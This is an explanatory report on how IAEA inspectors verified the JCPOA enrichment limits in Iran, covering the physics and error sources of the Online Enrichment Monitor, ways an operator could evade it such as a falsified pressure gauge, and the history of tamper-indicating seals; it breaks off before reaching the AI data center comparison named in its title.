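# Online enrichment monitors and electronic seals at Natanz and Fordow, and whether similar sensors could work in AI data centers

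## What were the monitors and seals in Iran meant to check?

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme for a period of years in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement is called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), usually known as the Iran nuclear deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, was not a party to the deal but agreed to check whether Iran kept to it. Its inspectors did much of this in person. They also used the Online Enrichment Monitor (OLEM), which measures the enrichment of uranium gas around the clock, and electronic seals, which record when someone opens or disturbs them and can report this electronically.

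The full arrangement ran for about five years, from 16 January 2016 until Iran withdrew its consent in February 2021. The deal is effectively no longer in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), and the IAEA has stopped almost all inspection work in Iran since the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. The equipment had a specific task, which was to help check compliance with a few numerical limits at plants that inspectors already knew well. That is the starting point for judging whether similar sensors could work in AI data centers.

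### Enrichment, and why the percentage matters

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in a power reactor or a bomb. Enrichment raises this percentage, which is called the enrichment level. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to about 3–5%, while weapon designers want about 90%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as "highly enriched", a definition the JCPOA's negotiators also used.

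Iran's plants enriched uranium in gas centrifuges. Operators heat uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a solid at room temperature, until it becomes a gas, then feed it into tall tubes that spin at very high speed. Molecules containing the heavier uranium-238 concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage further enriches gas from the stage before it.

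Gas enters a cascade through a feed header pipe and leaves in two streams, the enriched product and the depleted "tails", each through its own header pipe. These two headers lead to withdrawal stations, where staff cool the gas back into a solid inside transport cylinders. Because a header can collect gas from many cascades, a detector on one short stretch of pipe can cover the output of thousands of centrifuges.

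Most of the uranium-238 that must be removed to enrich uranium to 90% is already gone by the time the uranium is fit for a power reactor. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a plant kept all 7 and discarded only uranium-238, it would have to discard about 809 atoms to reach 3.67%, another 156 or so to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the tails, but the pattern is the same. A state with a large stock of reactor-grade gas therefore has a long head start towards a weapon, so the negotiators limited the size of the stock as well as its enrichment level.

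### The limits of 2015

The deal, attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67% for 15 years. For the same period, Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of UF6 enriched up to that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) puts the uranium in 300 kg of UF6 at 202.8 kg; the rest is fluorine.

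The third limit was on centrifuges. For ten years, Iran could operate at most 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type, in at most 30 cascades at its main plant at Natanz, the Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP). Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, report that the plant previously had more than 16,000 centrifuges. They estimate that producing enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 4,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment work. An IR-1 delivers somewhat less than one unit a year, so 5,060 of them would need roughly a year to make the material for one bomb from natural uranium, and less if they started from already enriched gas.

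The surplus machines stayed at Natanz. Iran moved about 10,000 IR-1s and 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m type into Hall B, a separate hall of the FEP, along with pipework, valves and other equipment from the dismantled cascades. It could take stored IR-1s out only to replace broken ones, one for one, after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. The IAEA counted 97 IR-1s withdrawn for that purpose in the three months or so before late February 2021. Hall B was a short distance from the production cascades, so inspectors had to be able to tell these permitted withdrawals from a secret attempt to rebuild capacity.

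Two smaller plants had their own rules. At the Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant (PFEP), the research plant at Natanz, Iran could keep testing newer centrifuges with uranium but could not accumulate any enriched product. It had to recombine the enriched and depleted streams through welded pipes, so the resulting uranium was effectively the same as the uranium fed in.

The Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP), a fortified underground site, had held about 3,000 IR-1s, about 700 of which were enriching uranium. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium or keep any nuclear material there for 15 years. It could leave 1,044 IR-1s in one wing and use up to 348 of them to separate stable isotopes of other elements. About 2,000 machines from Fordow went to the store in Hall B.

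These rules require different kinds of checks. Checking an enrichment ceiling requires repeated measurements for as long as the plant runs. For stored centrifuges, inspectors can count them once, then rely on seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved any since. Inspectors call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. At Fordow, they had to verify that no uranium had arrived. The rules there also required the IAEA to establish how much uranium residue remained from earlier enrichment, because without that baseline inspectors could mistake an old trace for a new violation.

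### From shipped samples to continuous readings

Before 2016, IAEA inspectors checked the enrichment level at Natanz by taking samples of material at the plant, and indirectly by collecting environmental samples, which can pick up stray particles of uranium. The samples went to the agency's laboratories in Austria. When the IAEA announced the new monitor, it said results could take three weeks or longer, mostly because of shipping.

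The main problem was that sampling was slow and intermittent, not that inspectors visited too rarely. Under an interim agreement that preceded the JCPOA, Iran already gave inspectors daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, according to a document circulated to the UN Security Council (2016). But inspectors could still wait weeks for a laboratory to measure a sample's enrichment. Even an accurate result applied only to the moment when they took the sample, so they had to infer the enrichment of the gas on the days in between.

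The OLEM addressed both problems. It calculates the enrichment level from a count of gamma rays from the uranium-235 in the pipe and the pressure and temperature of the gas, and it keeps working at night and between visits. Inspectors could check the result at the site. The IAEA had been planning such a tool for enrichment plants in general and sped up the work for Iran. It kept taking samples because its laboratories could measure more precisely than the monitor, but it expected to need fewer of them and save money.

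How much this added to security is debatable. Hibbs and Persbo (2015), in *Verification in Iran*, doubted that Iran would try to cheat at its declared plants. The IAEA had designed its methods for much larger facilities, and Hibbs and Persbo thought that evading inspectors at plants as small as Iran's would take many years, perhaps decades. Online monitors would make cheating there even riskier. They thought Iran was more likely to use a secret set of facilities. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter in a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, similarly concludes that inspectors could have high confidence about declared sites, but that finding hidden ones would depend mainly on intelligence agencies.

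This seems right for secret diversion, and it limits what the equipment could do, since a monitor on a pipe at Natanz can't detect enrichment at an undeclared plant. The case for speed is stronger if a government raises enrichment openly or in a hurry. A three-week wait is tolerable when it would take about a year to turn natural uranium into enough material for a bomb, but less so as the stock of enriched gas grows and the remaining work shrinks.

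### Which equipment stood at which plant

Under the JCPOA, the IAEA installed an OLEM only at the FEP. The clearest evidence is the agency's list of all the JCPOA equipment it removed in June 2022: 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at the FEP, and a device that measured flow at a heavy-water plant (IAEA, 2022). Fordow got its first enrichment monitor only in 2023, under a separate arrangement. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told its governing board that June that this was "the first time".

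The Natanz plant was idle on 16 January 2016, the day the limits took effect. The monitor was already in place when Iran resumed enrichment there a week later.

| Location | What Iran could do there | How the IAEA checked in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| FEP, production cascades | Enrich up to 3.67% with 5,060 IR-1s | OLEM, some sampling, access every day on request |
| FEP, Hall B | Store surplus centrifuges and pipework | Continuous monitoring, including seals and cameras |
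| PFEP | Test centrifuges without accumulating enriched uranium | Sampling, checks on the welded pipes, access every day on request |
| FFEP | Keep 1,044 IR-1s, with no nuclear material | Cameras, seals, access every day on request |

Public documents give less detail about the seals than about the monitors. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016), issued on 16 January, confirms that Iran had permitted electronic seals that communicate their status to inspectors within nuclear sites. The next report under that title, from 26 February, confirms that Iran still permitted them. Neither report specifies the types of seals, how many there were, or which plants had them.

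The IAEA sealed the boxes and computer cabinet of the OLEM at the FEP. It also kept the surplus equipment in Hall B, and some dismantled pipework that Iran stored at Fordow, under what it calls continuous monitoring. For the stored centrifuges, the JCPOA ties that phrase to "containment and surveillance", which in practice means cameras as well as seals and other barriers. Electronic seals would suit a storeroom that staff open now and then for spare parts, and the agency probably used some in Hall B. But the 2016 reports do not show which doors or containers had electronic seals and which had simpler ones.

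### What Iran owed and what it had merely allowed

As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Iran has had a binding safeguards agreement with the IAEA since May 1974, long before the JCPOA. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) gives its purpose as verifying that nuclear material does not go into weapons, and it remains in force for as long as Iran belongs to the NPT. Verification relies mainly on accounting, in which Iran declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements. Seals and cameras play a supporting part.

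That agreement does not limit enrichment levels or the number of centrifuges. A state can enrich to 20% or 60% and still comply, provided it declares the material and lets inspectors account for it. The 3.67% limit, which the OLEM was meant to check, existed only in the JCPOA.

The agency's powers under the older agreement are also limited. For routine inspections, inspectors have access to agreed "strategic points" in a plant. If the plant handles nothing enriched above 5%, Iran is normally entitled to a week's notice, though the agency may make some visits unannounced. The agency may take measurements and obtain samples, but it may install its own equipment or attach seals only if Iran has agreed to this in detailed annexes called Subsidiary Arrangements.

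Under the JCPOA, Iran also agreed to admit inspectors to all parts of the FEP and PFEP daily on request for 15 years. It agreed to allow online enrichment measurement and electronic seals for "15 years or longer", with the readings sent to IAEA working space inside each site. Iran also began to apply the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places, but only provisionally, without ratifying it.

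The JCPOA described these as "voluntary measures", and Iran stated in it that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. The safeguards agreement gives Iran no comparable way to stop unless it leaves the NPT. In May 2018, the United States announced that it was withdrawing from the JCPOA and reimposing sanctions.

A device's legal status therefore depended on the agreement that permitted it, not on what the device could do. The IAEA intended to install the same kind of monitor at enrichment plants in other countries as part of its ordinary safeguards work, but in Iran only the JCPOA permitted it. In February 2021, Iran announced that it would stop the voluntary measures, including the "use of modern technologies", but agreed to keep applying its safeguards agreement "fully and without limitation". The IAEA objected in particular to Iran suspending a rule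 on early notice of new nuclear facilities, because the rule was part of the Subsidiary Arrangements and Iran could not change it alone. Grossi had no such legal argument for keeping the enrichment monitor, though he warned that losing the JCPOA measures would seriously damage the agency's work.

Sixteen months later, Iran used the same distinction to decide which equipment had to go. Its letter of June 2022, quoted in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), demanded the removal of the OLEM, the heavy-water flow meter and the cameras that went "beyond Iran's CSA [safeguards agreement] commitments". The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) quotes Grossi as saying that another "forty-something" cameras would stay.

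## How does a monitor read the enrichment of gas through a pipe wall?

The online enrichment monitor (OLEM) sits on the outside of a header pipe and calculates the enrichment of the gas from gamma rays, pressure and temperature. The physics behind this calculation is old and reliable. The problems are uranium stuck to the inside of the pipe and a pressure reading that may come from the plant operator's own gauge.

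### Counting one isotope and inferring the rest

A gram of uranium-235 undergoes about 80,000 radioactive decays a second. Roughly 57% of those decays release a gamma ray with an energy of 186 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and most gamma rays of that energy pass through a few millimetres of aluminium.

The OLEM detects gamma rays with a sodium iodide crystal. A gamma ray that stops in the crystal produces a flash of light, brighter for higher energies, and a light sensor turns the flash into an electrical pulse. Electronics sort the pulses by size and, over ten minutes or so, build up a spectrum, a chart of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy. Uranium-235 produces a tall peak at 186 keV. *Modeling and Analysis Methods for an On-Line Enrichment Monitor* (Smith, Jarman and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical design. Its crystal is 7.6 cm across and 1.3 cm thick, and a tungsten collar around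 it, called a collimator, blocks much of the radiation from directions other than the pipe. The assembly sits inside a tamper-indicating enclosure and clamps onto the pipe, so nobody has to cut into the pipe to install it.

This detector can't measure the uranium-238 in the gas. In older material, radiation from the decay products of uranium-238 reveals its presence. But those products stay behind in the feed cylinder when the gas leaves, and the gas usually spends no more than a few hours in a cascade, which is too short for new ones to build up. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), in *OLEM* (2016), compares the gas to blue and yellow marbles rolling through a pipe, with the instrument measuring the share of yellow ones, which represent uranium-235. The instrument can count only the yellow marbles, however, and calculates the total from the density of the gas.

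### The formula

At the low pressures in a header pipe, UF6 behaves almost exactly like an ideal gas, so its density follows from two ordinary measurements:

ρ = PM / RT

Here ρ is the density in kilograms per cubic metre, P is the pressure in pascals, and T is the temperature in kelvin. M is the mass of one mole of UF6, 0.352 kg, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin.

The enrichment level then comes from a formula that March-Leuba, Garner and colleagues (2016), in *On Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) UF6 Tests for 1.5” Sch40 SS Pipe*, used at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee:

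E = K × C / ρ

E is the enrichment level in percent. C is the number of counts per second from uranium-235 in the gas, after subtracting counts from other sources. K is a calibration constant that accounts for everything that stays the same at one installation, such as the pipe's width, its wall thickness and the detector's size. Engineers find K by measuring gas of known enrichment or by simulating the detector and pipe on a computer.

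Together, the two formulas show that E is proportional to C × T / P. A pressure reading that is 1% too high therefore makes the calculated enrichment about 1% too low. These errors are relative, so at an enrichment level of 3.67%, a 1% error is about 0.04 percentage points.

### A worked example

A 10 cm length of pipe with a 10 cm bore holds about 0.79 litres. If it is filled with UF6 at 4,000 pascals (about 4% of atmospheric pressure) and 300 kelvin (27 °C), the formula gives a density of 0.565 kg per cubic metre, so the pipe contains 0.44 g of gas, of which 0.30 g is uranium. At the JCPOA's enrichment limit of 3.67%, about 11 mg of the uranium is uranium-235, which emits about 500 gamma rays of 186 keV every second.

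Most of the gamma rays miss the detector. Suppose it counts 2% of them, or 10 a second. Radioactive decay is random, and the typical uncertainty in a count is its square root, so a precision of 1% requires 10,000 counts, which takes about 17 minutes. If the enrichment rose to 4.5% while the pressure and temperature stayed the same, the count rate would rise by about 23%. If the gas were the only source of counts, an increase that large would be distinguishable from random variation in less than half a minute.

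The 2% is an assumption, but published measurements of count rates can replace it. In *Benchmark Gamma Spectroscopy Measurements of UF6 in an Aluminum Pipe* (2009), March-Leuba, Uckan and colleagues tested a thicker sodium iodide crystal on aluminium pipes containing gas of known enrichment. For a long four-inch pipe, they derived 0.186 counts a second per percent of enrichment per Torr of pressure. At that rate, the example pipe, which is at about 30 Torr (a Torr is about 133 pascals), would produce about 20 counts a second. Smith and colleagues checked their simulations against measurements with an OLEM prototype on a pipe of the same size. Those measurements imply about 42 counts a second, partly because they included a wider band of energies.

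| Set-up, scaled to 3.67% enrichment, 4,000 Pa and 300 K | Counts per second from the gas | Time to reach 10,000 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example, assuming 2% counted | 10 | 17 minutes |
| Four-inch aluminium pipe, thicker crystal (2009) | 20 | 8 minutes |
| Four-inch aluminium pipe, OLEM prototype | 42 | 4 minutes |
| 1.5-inch steel pipe, OLEM components (2014) | 4–10, depending on how analysts process the spectrum | 17–38 minutes |

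Random scatter in the gas signal is therefore a fairly small problem on a wide pipe. Smith and colleagues assumed in their simulations that the monitor would report an average every two hours, though the interval was to be negotiated with each operator. At 20 counts a second, two hours of counting reduces the scatter to about 0.3%. The IAEA's targets for total uncertainty were 1% for enriched product, 2% for feed and 3% for tails. Whether a monitor meets those targets depends mostly on errors that more counting does not remove.

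### Uranium stuck to the pipe

UF6 reacts with traces of moisture and with the oxide layer on aluminium, leaving a thin solid film of uranium on the inside of the pipe. Uranium-235 in the film emits gamma rays at 186 keV, the same energy as those from the gas, so the two sources cannot be distinguished from the peak alone.

An earlier study of a working plant, which Smith and colleagues cite, found that these deposits grew by about 90 micrograms per square centimetre a year at first and about 50 later. The heaviest reached about 650. Smith and colleagues treated 1,000 micrograms per square centimetre as the top of the normal range, which a deposit might reach after fifteen years or more. A deposit that heavy is less than two thousandths of a millimetre thick.

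Deposits on the pipe wall matter because the gas is so thin. In one case, the pipe holds gas enriched to 3.0% at 40 Torr and has a 1,000-microgram deposit of the same enrichment. The detector records about 35 counts a second, of which about 10 come from the deposit. Someone who ignored the deposit would calculate an enrichment of about 4.2%. At Natanz, an error of that size could have made a plant that was keeping to the deal appear to violate it.

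The OLEM solves this problem by using pressure changes that occur in normal operation. At many modern plants, when staff connect a cold, empty cylinder to a withdrawal station, the pressure in the header pipe drops sharply, then climbs again as the cylinder fills. Smith and colleagues modelled a rise from 10 to 50 Torr over ten hours. The gas signal rises and falls with the gas density, while the deposit signal stays the same.

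In the 40 Torr case, the gas supplies 25 counts a second and the deposit 10, so the detector records 35. If the pressure fell to 10 Torr at the same temperature, the gas would supply only about 6 and the deposit would still supply 10, for a total of about 16. If these two totals are plotted against pressure, a straight line through them reaches 10 counts a second at zero pressure, which is the deposit's contribution.

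The real calculation uses density instead of pressure, because the temperature changes too, and fits the line to 60 spectra of ten minutes each. The line's value at zero density is the background to subtract, which includes radiation from the deposit and any steady radiation from nearby pipes and cylinders. The slope is proportional to the enrichment, so it also provides a check on K if a laboratory sample has independently established the enrichment. Younkin, March-Leuba and Garner emphasise in *A Robust and Flexible Design for GCEP Unattended Online Enrichment Monitoring* that needing no radioactive source gives this method a practical advantage over other approaches.

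The method does need the pressure to vary while the enrichment and the deposit stay constant. Smith and colleagues simulated what happens when conditions are less helpful:

- With pressure moving only between 10.3 and 12.8 Torr, the estimate of the background drifted up and down in a ten-hour cycle, although the true background was constant. The calculated enrichment drifted with it.
- When the background suddenly became ten times larger, as might happen if staff parked uranium cylinders next to the detector, the monitor gave wrong answers for about eight to ten hours. They were too high at first, then briefly too low.
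- When the deposit grew tenfold over 120 hours, false jumps in enrichment appeared every ten hours, in step with the filling of cylinders.

The opposite error is presumably possible too. If staff took a cylinder away, the monitor would keep subtracting too much background, and the enrichment would look too low until the monitor updated its estimate. An operator might try to exploit this, but the rest of the spectrum offers some protection. A strong source near the detector raises the total background, and some sources add their own peaks, such as the one from caesium-137 at 662 keV.

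### Pipe walls and temperature

A thicker pipe wall lets fewer gamma rays out. *From the Lab to the Real World* (Lombardi, 2012), a doctoral thesis on sources of error in these monitors, gives a typical manufacturing tolerance of ±0.4 mm for a 4 mm pipe wall. At 186 keV, an extra 0.4 mm of aluminium stops a little over 1% of the gamma rays. That alone would exceed the IAEA's 1% target if engineers calibrated the monitor on one pipe and installed it on another. The error stays the same over time, though, so engineers can correct for it by analysing a gas sample from the monitored pipe in a laboratory.

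The density formula uses the temperature of the gas, but the temperature sensors are on the outside of the pipe, under insulation. Near room temperature, an error of 3 degrees changes the result by about 1%. Smith and colleagues assumed an error of half a degree, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The second effect is on the detector itself. As the sodium iodide and its electronics warm up or cool down, the 186 keV peak moves along the scale and changes width. If the software counts between two fixed points, part of the peak can fall outside them. March-Leuba and colleagues wrote in 2009 that people had called such detectors "very expensive temperature sensors". They fitted the known pattern of uranium-235 peaks to each spectrum so that the software follows the peak as it moves. They also noted that most systems automatically adjust the electronics to hold a reference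 peak in place.

### A pressure gauge that belongs to the operator

Pressure poses a different problem because the operator may control the measurement. The OLEM design lets the IAEA either install its own pressure sensor or attach a device that copies the signal from one of the operator's gauges. *Centrifuge Sentries* (Tyler 2020), an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, describes operator-controlled instruments as the usual source of pressure readings.

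The OLEM is installed downstream of a pump that combines and compresses the gas from many cascades, partly because of commercial secrecy. Pressures close to the centrifuges can reveal how a company runs its cascades, so operators generally have fewer objections to a monitor after the pump. The higher pressure there also makes the gas signal stronger relative to the signal from the deposits.

If the gas is really at 4.5% and the pressure gauge reads 23% too high, the calculated density is also 23% too high, and the monitor reports 3.67%. The pressure-change method would not reveal this error. When every reading is too high by the same factor, the points still fall on a straight line that meets zero density at the same place. Only the slope is lower, as it would be for less enriched gas. A gauge that was always off by a fixed number of Torr would be easier to notice, because it would shift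 the apparent background.

A laboratory sample would reveal either fault, so the IAEA had good reason to keep taking samples at Natanz. But sampling brings back part of the delay that the monitor was meant to remove. An independent measurement of density from outside the pipe would be better. *Acoustic Techniques for Density and Mass Flow in Enrichment Plants*, a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), reports that the IAEA wanted such a measurement for the next generation of OLEM, and proposes using sound to make it.

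Los Alamos tried to measure the gas pressure from the expansion of the pipe itself. A metal pipe expands very slightly as the pressure inside rises, and an optical sensor on its surface can detect a change in circumference of about the combined width of ten iron atoms. By 2020, according to Tyler, the prototype could measure pressure to within about 5%, and the team was aiming for 1%. At 5%, the sensor would be too imprecise to replace a good gauge, but it could still catch an operator whose gauge was wrong by 23%.

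### Tests on real gas and on simulated plants

March-Leuba and colleagues tested the OLEM's components at Oak Ridge from 4 to 15 August 2014. They clamped the detector to a 1.5-inch stainless steel pipe in a closed loop, through which a pump circulated UF6. They used gas at five enrichment levels (0.71%, 2.97%, 4.62%, 6.0% and 93.7%) and changed the pressure in steps between about 6 and 57 Torr. An infrared instrument measured how much of the gas was UF6. The detector recorded a spectrum every ten minutes, and the team averaged the spectra for each pressure.

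The count rate rose linearly with density, as expected. The team calculated K from the 4.62% gas, which they had measured at seven pressures and which gave the most consistent data, then checked it against the other four gases. The uncertainty in K was between about 1.3% and 2.6%, depending on how they processed the spectrum.

They concluded that K was consistent across the whole range, which is only loosely true. Applying the constants to their published counts gives enrichments between about 5.5% and 6.3% for the 6.0% gas, and from about 94% to an impossible 104% for the 93.7% gas. Some of this error comes from the pressure gauge, which was accurate to about 1 Torr, or 16% of the lowest pressure they used for the highly enriched gas. The test clearly shows that the instrument can tell reactor fuel from weapons material, but it is much weaker evidence that a monitor can hold an error of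 1% around a limit of 3.67%.

For that question, the simulations are more informative about random errors, though they leave out several other errors. Smith and colleagues built a virtual OLEM that generated simulated gamma-ray, pressure and temperature data and analysed them as the real instrument would. They first compared it with measurements on real UF6. The simulated count rates were 5–7% too low for gas at 0.71% and 6.0% uranium-235, and about 30% too low at 0.2%, where the signal was very weak.

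Smith and colleagues then simulated 3,000 cylinder fillings for each of eight combinations of enrichment and deposit. In relatively clean pipes, and when the pressure was high, the random error was well below the IAEA's targets. In pipes with heavy deposits, the targets were hard to meet at the start of each filling, when the pressure was low, especially for feed and tails. Averaging over a whole cylinder should reduce the random error. But the analysis excluded instrument drift and calibration errors, which they left to field trials.

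March-Leuba and colleagues also ran their software on 100 hours of artificial data for gas enriched to 5%, first with a background that rose and fell smoothly and then with one that changed in a single step. The average result was between 4.98% and 5.01%. This is consistent with the errors lasting eight to ten hours that Smith and colleagues found, because a long average can be very accurate even if the monitor was wrong for part of a day. But inspectors who want to catch a sudden change need the individual readings to be right.

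The best field result among these sources comes from a related instrument, the Advanced Enrichment Monitor, which Los Alamos installed in August 2011 at a commercial plant in Capenhurst, England. It used sodium iodide detectors and a pressure reading from the plant, much as the OLEM does. Lombardi reports that its error stayed well below 1% for almost two months. The conference presentation *Field Trial of LANL On-Line Advanced Enrichment Monitor for UF6 GCEP* also reports accuracy normally better than 1%, but mentions some jumps in the measurements. So an accuracy of 1% is possible in a working plant, at least when the operator wants the trial to succeed.

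### Older monitors and a possible successor

The OLEM's designers drew on the IAEA's experience with earlier online monitors (Ely, Lebrun and colleagues, 2014, *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)*). One of these, the Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO), dates from the early 1990s. Like the OLEM, it counted 186 keV gamma rays, but it measured the gas's density by shining radiation from a cadmium-109 source through the pipe, since denser gas absorbs more of the radiation.

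The source lost half its strength every 463 days, so staff typically had to replace it every two to four years and recalibrate the monitor. Secrecy also limited the monitor, because operators treated gas density and pressure as confidential, according to the Los Alamos paper *New generation enrichment monitoring technology for gas centrifuge enrichment plants*. CEMO only had to distinguish gas at around 4% from gas above 20%, and it did this reliably in trials. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Friend and Ide, 1994), written for the company that ran the plants, reports that a development model had monitored eight cascades at Capenhurst since July 1992. The model confirmed that they were producing low-enriched uranium and detected periods when the gas stopped flowing.

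The Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM) measured the total amount of uranium more directly. It used a cobalt-57 source to make the uranium emit X-rays, and a cooled germanium detector to count both these and the gamma rays from uranium-235. CHEM needed no pressure gauge, but it was more complicated and required another radioactive source. *IAEA Verification Experiment at the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes how the IAEA used it to confirm that a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, was diluting highly enriched uranium.

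CHEM could also distinguish gas from deposits without waiting for the pressure to change. Turning the narrow slit in its collimator by 90 degrees changed how much of the gas and how much of the wall the detector was exposed to, so two measurements were enough to work out both contributions. Smith and colleagues considered this for the OLEM but saw that it would make the instrument heavier, reduce the gas signal and require an inspector to come and turn the collimator.

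PNNL has now returned to the idea with a prototype called the UF6 Gas Enrichment Sensor (UGES). PNNL's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) describes an array of small cadmium-zinc-telluride detectors behind two different collimators, all working at once. Nothing has to rotate. Each set of detectors receives a different mixture of gas and deposit signals:

C₁ = a₁G + b₁D
C₂ = a₂G + b₂D

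C₁ and C₂ are the two count rates, G is the amount of uranium-235 in the gas, and D is the amount in the deposit. The four constants a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ come from calibration. With two equations and two unknowns, the software can solve for G at any moment. *Multi-detector system approach for unattended uranium enrichment monitoring* (2018) describes an earlier Los Alamos prototype that used the same principle, with one measurement mainly of the gas and another mainly of the deposit.

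The new sensor would improve on the OLEM by working in a pipe at constant pressure, without assuming that the enrichment stays constant for ten hours while the software fits a line. It would also save work. Correcting OLEM data for deposits takes a second step and expert analysts, and adds uncertainty, according to James Ely, who leads the project and earlier led the IAEA team that turned the OLEM prototype into a field instrument. The new sensor weighs less than 30 pounds (14 kg), about half as much as the OLEM.

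The two collimators separate uranium-235 in the gas from uranium-235 on the wall, but neither measures the total uranium in the gas. The calculation still needs the gas density from another source, so this method does not solve the gauge problem.

PNNL had tested the prototype only in its own laboratory when it announced the project in January 2026. The next stage was a trial at an IAEA centre in the United Kingdom that would run long enough for deposits to build up in the pipes. Nuclear News' *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (2026) reports that field tests would follow.

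### Gas that never passes the detector

All these instruments measure only the gas in front of them. In *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (2016), Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, the IAEA staff who deployed the monitor, count its position outside the cascade halls as an advantage because it is easier to install and maintain there. But that position also limits what the monitor can detect. Younkin and colleagues say the OLEM can give early warning if a plant as a whole starts making highly enriched uranium, but would not directly detect an operator who isolated one cascade and used it to make some.

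Suppose 30 identical cascades, each producing gas enriched to 3.67%, feed one header pipe. The operator disconnects one and sends its output elsewhere through a new pipe. The other 29 still produce gas at 3.67%, so the reading stays the same. The flow falls by about 3%, but the OLEM does not measure flow.

Even if the gas stayed in the header pipe, mixing could hide much of the change. A cascade that the operator had altered to produce gas at 20%, but at a tenth of its normal rate, would raise the average only from 3.67% to about 3.73%, a relative change of 1.5%, which is not far above the uncertainty the IAEA was aiming for. CEMO was much less precise, but it sat on the pipe from each cascade and could have detected this easily. The IAEA moved to the header pipe because a large modern plant has too many cascades to monitor one by one.

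An operator could also make more enriched uranium than declared while keeping it at the permitted level, and the OLEM would still show the correct percentage. To detect the extra production, inspectors also need to know how much gas is flowing or how much the cylinders weigh. Lebrun and colleagues point out that combining those figures with the enrichment readings would let inspectors track the quantity of uranium-235 entering and leaving the plant almost as it happens. In Iran, the monitor could therefore help inspectors check the 3.67% enrichment limit, but they could not check the 300 kg stockpile limit with it alone.

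The monitors cannot detect enrichment at undeclared plants. At declared plants, inspectors can look for new pipes and valves when they visit, and cameras and seals cover the time between visits.

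## How does an electronic seal show that something has been opened?

A seal gives inspectors evidence of whether something has been opened. If it is intact, they can conclude that nobody has opened whatever it closes, so they don't have to count or measure the contents again. Someone determined to get into a sealed room can still break the seal, and *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, a 2011 IAEA handbook, points out that the agency's seals offer no physical protection.

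A seal must show a lasting change if anyone opens it. It must also be unique, so that nobody can replace it with an identical one. Inspectors also have to examine the container and the wire or fibre that holds it shut, because someone could cut a hole in the back of the container and leave the seal intact.

### Seals that inspectors have to examine

Since the 1960s, the IAEA's standard seal has been a small copper and brass cap on a loop of wire. When the agency installs a seal, it keeps an image of the random scratches and smears of solder inside the cap. An inspector later removes the seal and takes it to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the inside with the image. In 2011, they were checking about 20,000 seals a year. The caps are cheap and easy to attach, but nobody knows for certain that a seal is genuine until staff check it in Vienna.

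Inspectors can check a passive fibre-optic seal called COBRA on site. It has a loop of many thin plastic fibres instead of a wire, and closing the seal fixes the ends of the fibres in a random pattern. The inspector shines light into the loop and records an image of the pattern, then does the same on a later visit and compares the two images.

The agency has also developed a successor to the metal cap. The IAEA describes it as no larger than a coin, and inspectors can check it on site with a handheld device. According to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a plan for equipment and methods that need outside support, the agency authorised this seal in late 2021 and expected to use the old and new types side by side for two or three years.

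| Seal | How inspectors check it | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Adhesive tape | Look for damage or distortion | Temporary sealing, for 24 hours or less |
| Metal cap | Remove it and send it to Vienna | Containers, cabinets and the IAEA's own equipment |
| New passive seal | Handheld device on site | Replacing the metal cap |
| COBRA | Compare images of the fibre ends on site | General purposes |
| Ultrasonic bolt | Send sound through the bolt and compare the echoes | Spent fuel under water |
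| EOSS (electronic) | Read the log with a dedicated reader, or remotely | Long-term sealing of places that people need to enter |

The first five can show whether someone has opened them, but not when. If an inspector finds a broken metal seal six months after the last visit, the container could have been open for a minute or for most of that time. Metal caps also work only once, so a door that staff open every day would need a new one every day.

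### Pulses of light in a loop

The IAEA's first electronic seal, VACOSS, dates from the late 1970s. *The Design and Quality Assurance of the VACOSS Series Production Model* (Richter, Stein and colleagues, 1988) describes a battery-powered microprocessor that monitored the opening and closing of an optical fibre. VACOSS's replacement, the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS), came out of a German programme that supports the agency (Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues, 2004). The agency was still using EOSS when the JCPOA took effect, so it probably used these seals in Iran.

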